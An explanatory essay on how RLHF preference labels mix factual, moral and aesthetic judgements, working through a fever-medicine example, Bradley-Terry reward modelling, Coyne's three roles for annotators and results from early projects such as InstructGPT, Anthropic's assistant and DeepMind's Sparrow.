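# Combining factual, moral and aesthetic judgements in the preference data that trains AI values

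## What a preference label records and how it trains a model

Companies that build AI chat systems first train a language model to predict text. They then adjust it in further rounds, known as post-training, until it answers questions in a way people find useful. One long-established post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called annotators read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The record of each pick is called a preference label, and developers use a large collection of these labels to train the model.

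Developers took up the method because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good reply. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. Only the question has a right answer, so for the poems developers have to use a reader's preference instead. Comparison is also practical because people can usually tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Many requests to a chat system, however, fall somewhere between the factual question and the poems.

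A parent might ask an AI how much medicine to give a feverish child, and whether it would be wrong to send her to school in the morning. Reply A is accurate and plain. Reply B gets one fact about the medicine wrong but is warm and well laid out. Both advise keeping the girl at home. A's reason is fairness to the other families, while B emphasizes the child's comfort and adds that a parent who cannot miss work is not a bad parent. An annotator reads both replies and chooses B.

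### From a choice to a trained model

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study, Coyne (2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Annotators rank replies by some criterion. If several people ranked the same replies, the developers merge their rankings. The developers then train a reward model on the result, which can score any reply, and use its scores to fine-tune the language model.

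In the fever case, the reward model's training data consist of the parent's prompt, the chosen reply (B) and the rejected reply (A). The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that lets it output a single number for a given prompt and reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise B's number relative to A's, and does the same for every other pair in the dataset.

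Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes the usual goal as maximising reward subject to a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. No annotator has to read these new replies. Whatever the reward model learned from the choice of B, whether to score warmth highly or to overlook that particular error, can now affect answers about tax returns and grief as well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, omits the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains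 the language model directly on the preference pairs.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that developers had seldom released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although annotators' values enter the system through these models. They also traced the use of reward models to the assumption that all human preferences can be quantified and measured. This assumption is much older than computing, and they followed it through Bentham's hedonic calculus and Frank Ramsey's work on probability. In RLHF it usually takes the form of the Bradley-Terry model.

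### The Bradley-Terry model

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 as a way of turning paired comparisons into scores. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability where it was.

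To fit the scores to the labels, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the annotator in fact made:

loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7 before training on the fever pair. The gap r(A) − r(B) is 0.5 and exp(−0.5) is about 0.607, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.607, or about 0.62. The probability for B is about 0.38. The annotator chose B, so the loss is −ln(0.38), or about 0.97. If she had chosen A, it would have been about 0.47. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which here means raising B's score relative to A's. The loss falls to about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and to about 0.47 when B's score is half a point higher.

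When a pair has many labels, the loss is lowest at a specific gap between the two scores. If 70 of 100 annotators choose B, the best prediction for B is 0.7, which requires B's score to be higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training in general as adjusting the reward model's win probabilities until they match the win rates among the human labels.

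A score of this kind measures only how a reply compares with the alternatives. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often incorrect, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. The score also leaves out how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, annotators marked their preferences on an eight-point scale from strongly A to strongly B, but the researchers reduced each mark to a choice between A and B before training the reward model.

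### Factual, normative and aesthetic judgements

At least three kinds of judgement can lead an annotator to choose B, and they differ in what would make them correct. A factual judgement is correct if it matches how the world is. Whether the amount of medicine in a reply is safe for a small child depends on pharmacology, regardless of what annotators think. A normative judgement concerns what is right, permissible or harmful, and its correctness depends on a moral or social standard. Examples include whether sending a sick child to school wrongs the other families, and whether it is acceptable to reassure a parent who does it. An aesthetic judgement concerns style, tone, form or layout, and depends on taste.

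Coyne sorts annotation tasks in a similar way, by the kind of standard used to judge the answer. Some standards hold whatever anyone believes, and his example is the correct dosage of a medication. Offensiveness, he says, depends on what some community believes or values. He finds no objectively correct answer to whether a model should sound excited or neutral. His categories don't quite match the three kinds above, because he groups the cultural appropriateness of a tone with offensiveness, as something a community settles. That seems right for some cases, such as a reply to a frightened parent that is too jolly by a shared standard of decency. An annotator who marks the reply down for that is making a normative judgement about style.

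Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a normative judgement correct. Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, so a person can be mistaken about the school question much as she can be mistaken about a dose. Others hold that moral standards come from people's attitudes or conventions, or that there is nothing for a moral judgement to be correct about. Coyne leaves this open. He allows that annotators might supply evidence about "objective facts (moral or otherwise)", and he calls the developers' choice "effectively a metaethical question", that is, one about the nature of morality. The answer matters for how developers treat disagreement among annotators. If moral judgements have an independent standard, a lone dissenter may be right, and it makes sense to look for people with good moral judgement. If the standard is what a community accepts,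 developers need a fair sample of that community.

The annotator who chose B may have missed the error and preferred B's layout, which would make her choice a matter of taste. She may have noticed the error but thought it minor, and chosen B because it does not scold a parent who has to work. In that case, a normative judgement outweighed a factual one. Or she may have wrongly believed that A contained the error. In every case, she produces the same triple, the loss is 0.97, and the scores move by the same amount. A developer could not use this data to discard the false belief about A while keeping the objection to scolding, because the data records neither.

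A preference score combines more than factual, moral and aesthetic judgements. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on his textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface she used to compare the answers. Influences that shape a label but are not recorded are called hidden context. Anyone who wants to know the reasons for a label has to infer them. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used a language model to read 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two models, and propose the preferences behind their choices, such as a liking for concise answers. The proposals may well be good guesses, but a binary choice cannot confirm them, since a short answer can also win because the long one contained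 a mistake.

### Four choices in collecting labels

How much of an annotator's judgement the preference data records depends on decisions developers make before training. Coyne sorts these decisions into four groups: who labels the data, what developers ask the annotators, how they check the labels, and how they combine them.

AI developers have differed in how they select labellers. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI counted it against prospective annotators if they agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. In the same year, Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement and banned only a few who produced very poor data. Expertise matters most for the factual part of a judgement. A paediatric nurse would probably catch the error in Reply B, which a crowdworker in a hurry might miss. In a human evaluation for *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*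 (2025), Amazon Mechanical Turk workers needed an approval rate of at least 95 per cent on past jobs and earned one cent per comparison, which gave them little reason to look anything up.

The labeller can also be an AI. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI-made preference labels perform about as well as human ones, though the leading companies still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mixture they use. Replacing human labellers with AI can change the aesthetic judgements in the labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared human and AI preferences between replies in markdown (text with headings, bullets and bold type) and replies in ordinary prose. Two human annotators, judging 30 pairs, chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it between 17 and 40 percentage points more often, while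 the fifth, GPT-4o, stayed close to the human rate. The human rate is a rough estimate because it rests on 60 verdicts from two people, so the smaller of those gaps could be partly chance, but the largest is harder to explain that way. A judge that prefers markdown could favour Reply B for its better layout before considering whether it was accurate.

Developers can ask annotators for an overall label, which is one choice covering every quality of the reply, or a per-aspect label, which covers a single named quality such as accuracy or tone. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) gives a simple example of asking separate questions. Its 100 annotators, all from one university, saw an AI-written answer and a real answer from a discussion platform side by side, in random order, without knowing which was which. They chose which one looked more like the work of a real user, and then which one they would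 prefer to like or endorse. The instructions told them to treat these as separate judgements, so an annotator could record that an answer seemed artificial and that she preferred it anyway. The endorsement question still produced an overall label that mixed accuracy, morals and style.

How narrow a named aspect is depends on its definition. Workers in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* had to balance helpfulness and verbosity, and their instructions defined a helpful answer as one that addresses the question "directly and correctly", stays on topic and gives useful information. An annotator following that definition would have to weigh Reply B's error against whatever else B does well to reach a single judgement of helpfulness. Wording also affects whose standard the annotator applies. Coyne contrasts asking which reply best fits company policy with asking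 whether most people would find a reply offensive. He connects such wordings to the different roles annotators can play, from stand-ins for the designers to representatives of the public.

Developers usually check labels in one of two ways. They compare an annotator's labels with "gold" labels that they wrote themselves, or they measure how often annotators agree with each other, using statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If the developers looked up the medicine and labelled the fever pair A, a gold-label check counts the annotator's choice of B as a mistake, but an agreement check won't flag it if most of her colleagues also missed the error. People may reasonably like different things in tone or layout, so low agreement there doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was careless.

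The last step is to merge the annotators' labels. Suppose two of three annotators prefer B in the fever pair. A majority vote, the rule in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, produces a single label for B. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark for whether models apply a user's stored preferences only where they fit, kept an item only if all three of its annotators agreed. It excluded, for example, unusual formatting styles that some annotators might find more readable and others might think out of place in formal writing. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, which needs clear right answers, but applied to training data it would remove the fever pair and many other disputes over taste and propriety.

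A developer could also keep all three labels. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is then lowest when B's score exceeds A's by log 2, about 0.69, which gives a predicted probability of two thirds that B is chosen. With only the majority label, the loss for the pair keeps falling as B's lead grows. The rest of the data limits the gap, as does the common practice, which Lambert describes, of training a reward model on its data only once to avoid overfitting. Under the majority label, the annotator who chose A has no effect on the scores, even though they may have been the only one of the three to notice the error.

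## The case for a single overall preference

The annotator in the fever case had to weigh a wrong fact against warmth, layout and a kinder view of working parents, and she reported only her overall preference. Many developers have deliberately asked for such labels. People weigh these qualities together, and how they do so depends on the request. A single choice captures the outcome with little effort.

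### Weighing in context

Cheng (2026), a critic of preference labels, describes this weighing clearly in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without experiments. Cheng points out that "better" covers accuracy, tone, brevity, safety and dozens of other qualities, and that their importance depends on who is asking and why. The qualities also affect each other. The right amount of detail depends on how much the reader already knows, and it changes what counts as helpful or concise.

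Fixed weights cannot reproduce such judgements. Suppose a developer scores replies for accuracy and warmth, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. An annotator compares two replies in each of two conversations, and both times the warmer reply scores two points higher on warmth and one point lower on accuracy. In the first conversation, about a letter of condolence, she prefers the warmer reply, so twice the weight on warmth must exceed the weight on accuracy. In the second, about a dose of medicine, she prefers the more accurate reply, so the reverse must be true. Both choices are sensible, but no pair of weights can produce both.

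The developer could weight factual, moral and aesthetic judgements differently for medicine and for condolence. But a parent of a feverish child might ask about a dose and raise a moral worry in the same message, so the developer would also need rules for messages that mix topics, and for how serious an error is. A reward model makes such rules unnecessary because it takes in the prompt together with the reply, and so can learn to weigh accuracy more heavily in some conversations than in others.

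The argument for overall labels assumes only that nobody can write down in advance how to weigh factual, moral and aesthetic judgements, but that a model can learn a usable approximation from many choices. Cheng holds that no finite set of examples can fully specify the weighting either, and so rejects preference labels. An approximation may still be good enough to train on, but only experiments can show whether it is.

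### One question and one score

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each reply. A developer who collects separate scores for accuracy, decency and style must still combine them, and the rule for combining them is a judgement about how much each quality matters. Defenders of overall labels see little gain in leaving that judgement to an engineer, who has to make it for all conversations at once. The annotator can read both replies and consider whether the wrong fact in Reply B could hurt the child or concerns only the flavour of the syrup.

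Asking only for an overall preference also saves time. An annotator has to read the prompt and the replies whatever she is asked, but each extra question takes more of her time. With a fixed budget, a developer who asks three questions about each pair gets labels for fewer pairs.

### How the early projects collected labels

Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF for language models to an OpenAI project described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Annotators read a passage and picked the best of four continuations or summaries. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good annotators often used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as the model changed.

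In one task, annotators picked the most "positive and happy" continuation of a story. Their instructions also told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, so each label combined a judgement of mood with a normative one. A coding error showed that the model had learned the normative judgement. The error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that normally keeps the text natural. Because both were reversed, the prose stayed fluent, and the model soon wrote sexually explicit text whatever the story's opening.

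Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, with more weight on the qualities nearer the top, but warned annotators that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". The researchers taught the weighting by example instead. New annotators labelled a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

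The same team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. On a subset with several labels, using the most common of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. However, removing low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and removing annotators with poor agreement did not help. These results favour collecting many cheap labels.

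OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general requests with InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs for training from one reading of the prompt. OpenAI screened candidates using the 75 per cent threshold for agreement with researchers, both in ranking replies and in flagging sensitive text. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and reported the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

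Under the InstructGPT instructions, annotators judged whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness included some matters of style, such as using clear language and not rambling, and harmlessness included treating people with kindness and respect. Annotators had to combine all three qualities in one ranking, and the order of priority changed during the project. Helpfulness came first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first in the final evaluations. Even then, annotators could favour a reply that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

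The fever question is medical, so the exception would not apply. An annotator following the evaluation rule should normally choose Reply A, though under the training rule she could well have chosen B. Even the longer evaluation rule left her to decide what counted as "slightly" less truthful. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested she ask herself which reply she would rather receive from a customer assistant.

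Anthropic gave its annotators less guidance, largely letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to work best where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful and honest reply in conversations where they asked for help, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke bad behaviour.

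Anthropic's data therefore came from two broad questions, so the weighing of help against harm depended partly on how much of each kind of data the researchers used. Their main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. A reward model trained mostly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture taught it both, and larger models depended less on the exact proportions. This supports the defenders' point that someone has to weigh help against harm, since part of that task passed from the annotators to the people who mixed the data.

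### Agreement and improvement

Annotators in these projects agreed with each other and with the researchers more often than chance, but far from always. Chance agreement is 25 per cent when choosing among four options and 50 per cent when choosing between two.

| Project and task | Annotators with each other | Annotators with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations (best of four) | 38% | 44% | 62% |
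| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries (best of four) | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries (pairs) | 72% | 77% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, general requests (rankings) | 73% | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues, conversations (pairs) | – | 63% | – |

The researchers on the second summary project had set their own standard for a good summary, yet they disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons. A defender of a single overall preference can take this as evidence that even they had no formula for judging summaries, but it could also be noise, since many pairs were close. OpenAI's screening probably does not explain the agreement on InstructGPT, because a separate group of annotators who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other slightly more often, at 77 per cent.

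With only 5,000 labels per task, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model whose continuations annotators preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for vivid description. Annotators also preferred it 77 per cent of the time to a model trained with an automatic sentiment score learned from Amazon reviews, so for this task, at least, human choices were a better training signal than the automatic score.

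Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators preferred summaries from their smaller preference-trained model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the improvement came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries, but with length controlled, annotators still preferred the larger one's summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time. Annotators also rated coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, and the preference-trained models scored higher than the imitative ones on all three. This is probably the best evidence for overall labels in these projects, since the training data had never separated those qualities.

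Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where a reply should use only material from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3, even though annotators had put helpfulness before truthfulness when labelling the training data. Preference labels cannot explain all of this improvement, because the model also learned from replies that annotators wrote. Anthropic's reward model picked the better reply 86 per cent of the time on pairs that its researchers had compiled earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people in another group's study averaged 75 per cent.

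All these results are better evidence about usefulness than about morals. By OpenAI's count, only about 1 per cent of the prompts for training InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgement, while nearly half asked for writing. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But they warned that researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard where people might disagree about how a model should behave, and that members of the affected groups should help to set the standard in those cases.

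Broad comparisons remain common. Coyne (2026) calls RLHF the dominant method of fine-tuning on annotators' preferences, and says that annotators almost always compare or rate replies on some value such as helpfulness or harmfulness. Coyne is describing the field as a whole and gives no figures for individual companies. The leading companies guard their labels, so outsiders can't easily tell how many still come from one overall question.

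### Weights that nobody stated

The main objection to overall labels is that nobody states the weights, so nobody can check whether anyone would endorse them. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions instead. Ziegler and colleagues also had doubts after their summary experiments, because an annotator may know whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete and still struggle to say consistently which flaw matters most. They suggested asking annotators to describe the problems or correct the summary, since two people who disagree about the worst flaw may still agree that each has found a real one.

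Their own data gave copying a weight that nobody had intended. Annotators preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. A simple rule that copied each post's first three sentences did slightly better. The researchers suspected that annotators had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the labels rewarded copying because it was easy to check.

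The InstructGPT researchers put helpfulness first in the training labels, even though they wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". They did so because prioritising those two would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request.

Defenders can answer by appealing to revealed preference, the economists' term for a preference that people show by choosing. People are often poor at describing how much weight they give to different considerations. The annotator might say, in general terms, that accuracy always comes first in a medical answer, but when she compares two replies, she may find that a slip about the flavour of the syrup matters less than a remark that shames a parent. On this view, her choice is better evidence of her preference than her stated rule, because she made it with the details in front of her. Lambert and colleagues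 note a similar debate about whether recommendation systems should follow the preferences that users state or the ones that their behaviour implies.

This argument is convincing for tone and length, where the annotator can see everything that matters, but much weaker for facts. If she never noticed the error in Reply B, her choice doesn't show how much she values accuracy. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work, although the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. Presumably few wanted broken links, and most probably hadn't clicked on them.

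A choice can also differ from what the person would endorse. Lambert and colleagues cite the economist Albert Hirschman for the view that people have preferences about their own preferences. An annotator might choose a flattering reply while wishing that flattery affected her less. Her label would record the choice but not the wish, which she would have to state separately.

Stated reasons seem to matter too. In the second summary project, researchers agreed on 65 to 80 per cent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed with each other. Some may have given way to a colleague. Others probably changed their minds after hearing about an error they had missed or a consideration they had underrated, so their first choice was a poor guide to what they valued.

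## The case for collecting each kind of judgement separately

The obvious way to find out whether an annotator overlooked a wrong fact or disliked a scolding tone is to ask about accuracy, decency and style separately. Coyne argues for this on philosophical grounds. He thinks the questions need different annotators as well as different wording, because judging whether a dose is correct is a different job from judging whether a remark is insulting.

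### Three roles for annotators

Coyne calls the simplest role annotators can play "extension". In this role they stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every reply, and each annotator should answer as she thinks the designers would. If the designers disagree with one of her answers, they can freely overrule her, since the only aim was to reproduce their view.

In the evidence role, annotators know or notice things that the designers don't. A designer who expected a different answer would still be wrong to ignore a pharmacist's warning about a dose. The evidence can be about a fact, such as the dose, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most parents would find a remark insulting. Annotators need relevant knowledge to give evidence about facts, but those who give evidence about a community may either be good at sensing what other people think or belong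 to a representative sample of it, as in an opinion poll.

In the third role, authority, the annotators' choice binds the designers because of who made it, whether or not it was correct. Authority gives designers a direct reason to act, whereas evidence gives them a reason to believe something, and they then work out what to do. Coyne describes annotators in this role as a "mini-legislature". A lone crowdworker lacks this authority, but he thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company consents to follow their decisions. He draws on philosophers who argue for choosing political representatives by lot.

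Coyne calls annotators authorities only in the sense that they can give others somewhat binding reasons, which does not require issuing commands, so the term is less grand than it may seem. A more serious worry is that the company hires the annotators and writes their questions, so it is hard to see how it could be answerable to them. Coyne points out that governments set up agencies and then let them operate independently, which shows that such an arrangement is possible. But a panel of annotators would have only the company's word to rely on, without the law that usually backs an independent agency.

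The roles of evidence and authority can be combined. In an example Coyne takes from the philosopher David Estlund, a jury's verdict carries weight partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are chosen at random. Extension and authority cannot be combined, because selecting people for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority depends on. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because annotators would have two standards to follow, unless the designers themselves want annotators to follow the facts or the public's views.

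### What each role requires

The annotators' role affects all four of the choices that developers make when they collect labels. The table summarises Coyne's recommendations.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check | How to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Designers' gold labels, or agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
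| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or good judges of what others think | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

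Agreement between annotators is a good check when there is a fact to find. Suppose five nurses judge a dose independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time. By the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. Any two nurses will agree on 68 per cent of doses, so a rate near 50 per cent would suggest that they were guessing. Adding annotators helps only if they are more often right than wrong. If each nurse is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five will be right about 32 per cent of the time, so a developer has to find knowledgeable annotators before counting their votes.

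The same statistic misleads when the aim is to represent a population. If 60 per cent of parents find a remark insulting and 40 per cent don't, two parents picked at random will agree only 52 per cent of the time, even if both read carefully and the sample is perfect. A developer who kept dropping annotators until agreement reached 90 per cent would have a pool in which about 95 per cent held the same view. The resulting dataset would be consistent but would misrepresent parents. Gold labels fail here too, because they measure how far annotators' judgements differ from the designers' rather than what parents think.

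### How projects confuse the roles

Coyne describes three failures, all of which can occur in a single project. In the first, which he calls self-defeat, one part of the process works against another. For example, a developer might want labels that reflect community standards but remove annotators who disagree with the designers. Another might recruit a wide range of people to learn about different kinds of harm, but then average their answers.

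Coyne finds milder cases in the two early chat projects. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, which is extension, but their screening of candidates on sensitive speech looks to him like a search for evidence. The candidates' self-assessments fit his charge, but the flagging test fits it less well, because the researchers scored it by agreement with their own answers. At Anthropic, crowdworkers mostly applied their own ideas of help and harm, but the researchers ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which mixed the researchers' judgement into the labels. Coyne allows that this may have been necessary in practice.

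Vague instructions cause what Coyne calls fragmentation. An InstructGPT annotator deciding whether a reply was harmless could reasonably apply company policy, her own moral views or those of her community. In the fever case, one annotator might reject Reply A because she thinks OpenAI wouldn't want its model to moralise, another because she thinks A's argument about fairness is wrong, and a third because she expects most parents to resent it. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. He has no measurements of this, but a DeepMind experiment described below gives the idea some support.

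He worries most about misattribution, when a company's public account of its annotation doesn't match what it did. For example, a company might announce that a representative public panel had shaped its model, although its staff had screened the panel and overruled it. If the model then did harm, the panel would seem partly responsible, even though the company had kept control throughout.

### Matching roles to judgements

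Coyne chooses a role for each task according to the standard that the answer has to meet. Factual accuracy calls for evidence from people who know the subject, since designers of language models have no special knowledge of medicine. Offensiveness calls for evidence about what the community thinks. He assigns style to extension because the company has a right to decide how its own product speaks, although annotators may know more than the designers about what customers like. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, either extension or authority can be appropriate. He prefers authority for political controversies because he thinks a handful of designers shouldn't decide them for everyone.

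Under this scheme, nurses would check the dose in the fever replies, a sample of parents would say whether a remark was insulting, and the company would choose the layout. It is harder to say which role suits the question of whether it is wrong to send the girl to school, because that depends on whether moral questions have correct answers. Coyne acknowledges that extension has the practical advantage of leaving no doubt about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

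Coyne's hardest example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Joe Biden won, so by Coyne's test this looks like a matter for evidence. Coyne accepts that there is a fact here but assigns the case to public authority because, he argues, refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

Treating who won the election and whether the model should say so as separate questions mostly removes the apparent contradiction. Election records show who won. A panel could then decide whether the model should answer, without having the power to decide that Donald Trump won.

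In practice, the two questions are harder to separate. A panel member who believes that Trump won will probably prefer a refusal to an answer that names Biden. If the developers treated the panel's votes as evidence, they could discount hers because it rests on a mistake, but under the authority model they have to count it in full. A majority of such members could keep a true and easily checked answer from anyone who asked for it. The same could happen with vaccines, or even with the dose of a children's medicine if it became a partisan issue.

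Coyne says that annotators' discretion can have limits. One sensible limit would be to let a panel decide how a model discusses a disputed fact, such as whether it mentions the dispute, but not whether it withholds the fact. Someone would still have to use evidence to decide which disputed claims are facts. Coyne's argument for public authority is more convincing for questions such as whether a model should say which candidate deserved to win.

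### Asking about one rule at a time

Developers had separated some of these judgements long before Coyne wrote. An early example is Sparrow, an experimental chat system from DeepMind that answered factual questions and could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided the goals of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice.

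Paid raters did two kinds of task to train Sparrow. In the first, they picked the best of several replies and judged whether each reply was plausible and, if it quoted a web page, whether the page supported it. In the second, they tried to make Sparrow break a single rule, then reported whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the raters' overall choices and another on the rule judgements, and used both in reinforcement learning.

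Raters preferred Sparrow's replies to those of versions guided only by a written prompt. When they tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8 per cent of the time. When it gave evidence, they judged the reply plausible and supported by that evidence 78 per cent of the time. Training only on raters' overall choices made the model more popular but also more likely to break rules. Sparrow still did badly on several rules, including those on medical advice, insults and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suspected that they had collected too little data on these rules, and that raters who had never worked on the rule task sometimes chose rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

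They also tested whether specific rules work better than one general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a violation, and two raters judged each conversation against every rule. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 for the specific rules, after they merged the answers about specific rules into a single verdict on whether any had been broken. We would expect this result from fragmentation, because the vaguer question left raters more room to apply different standards. But the specific rules also covered fewer harms, and a narrower question can be easier to agree on even if it isn't a better question.

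In a second comparison, the researchers trained two classifiers using the same human labels. One learned to predict whether a conversation broke a particular rule, and the other only whether it broke any rule. The researchers then tested both on detecting conversations that broke at least one rule. The score was the probability of ranking a rule-breaking conversation above one that broke none, where 0.5 is chance. The rule-specific classifier scored 0.85 and the other 0.77. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. The training methods also differed, so the separate rules may not explain the whole gap.

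Coyne classes Sparrow under evidence, because whether a reply offers financial advice looks like a matter of fact. The raters did report facts, but these were about whether replies broke rules that DeepMind's staff had written, so Sparrow seems closer to a mixture of extension and evidence.

### Marking and correcting errors

Annotators can also point to the exact place where a reply goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers read a question, some reference passages and a model's answer. The workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked statements that were false or that the passages did not support, and noted missing information. The same group of workers also chose the better answer overall from pairs of answers, and they agreed less often on these choices than on each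 type of error.

The researchers trained one language model using a separate reward model for each of the three types of error, and another using the overall preferences. On 200 test questions, the workers found fewer false statements and fewer irrelevant or incoherent passages in the first model's answers. They judged its answer more complete on 19.5 per cent of the questions and less complete on 9.5 per cent. Training on overall preferences also reduced false statements, but it made the answers more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.

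The workers also compared the answers for overall quality, which should have favoured the model trained on overall preferences. They preferred the model trained on specific errors 30.5 per cent of the time and the model trained on overall preferences 24.5 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. That lead of 12 questions out of 200 could easily be chance, and the results for particular errors are more convincing.

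When Wu and colleagues left out the reward model for facts, the answers scored highest for relevance but also contained many invented facts. Relevance and accuracy can therefore conflict, and a developer with only one score might not notice. With separate scores, the developer can see the conflict but has to decide how much weight to give each score.

This experiment tested two changes at once, because the workers both named the type of error and marked where it was. Location may matter a good deal by itself. In a second experiment, which used an automatic toxicity score and had only one type of error, scoring each sentence instead of the whole text reduced average toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The question-answering labels in the first experiment included no moral judgements, so that experiment is better evidence for separating factual errors from other defects than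 for separating facts from values.

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked a model's descriptions of images and rewrote only the parts that didn't match the picture. The original and corrected descriptions formed a preference pair. Because the two were otherwise identical, the annotator's taste in tone or layout could not explain the preference. The method would work well on Reply B in the fever case. An annotator could correct the fact about the medicine and keep the kind words to the parent, so the pair would teach the model accuracy without teaching it to be cold.

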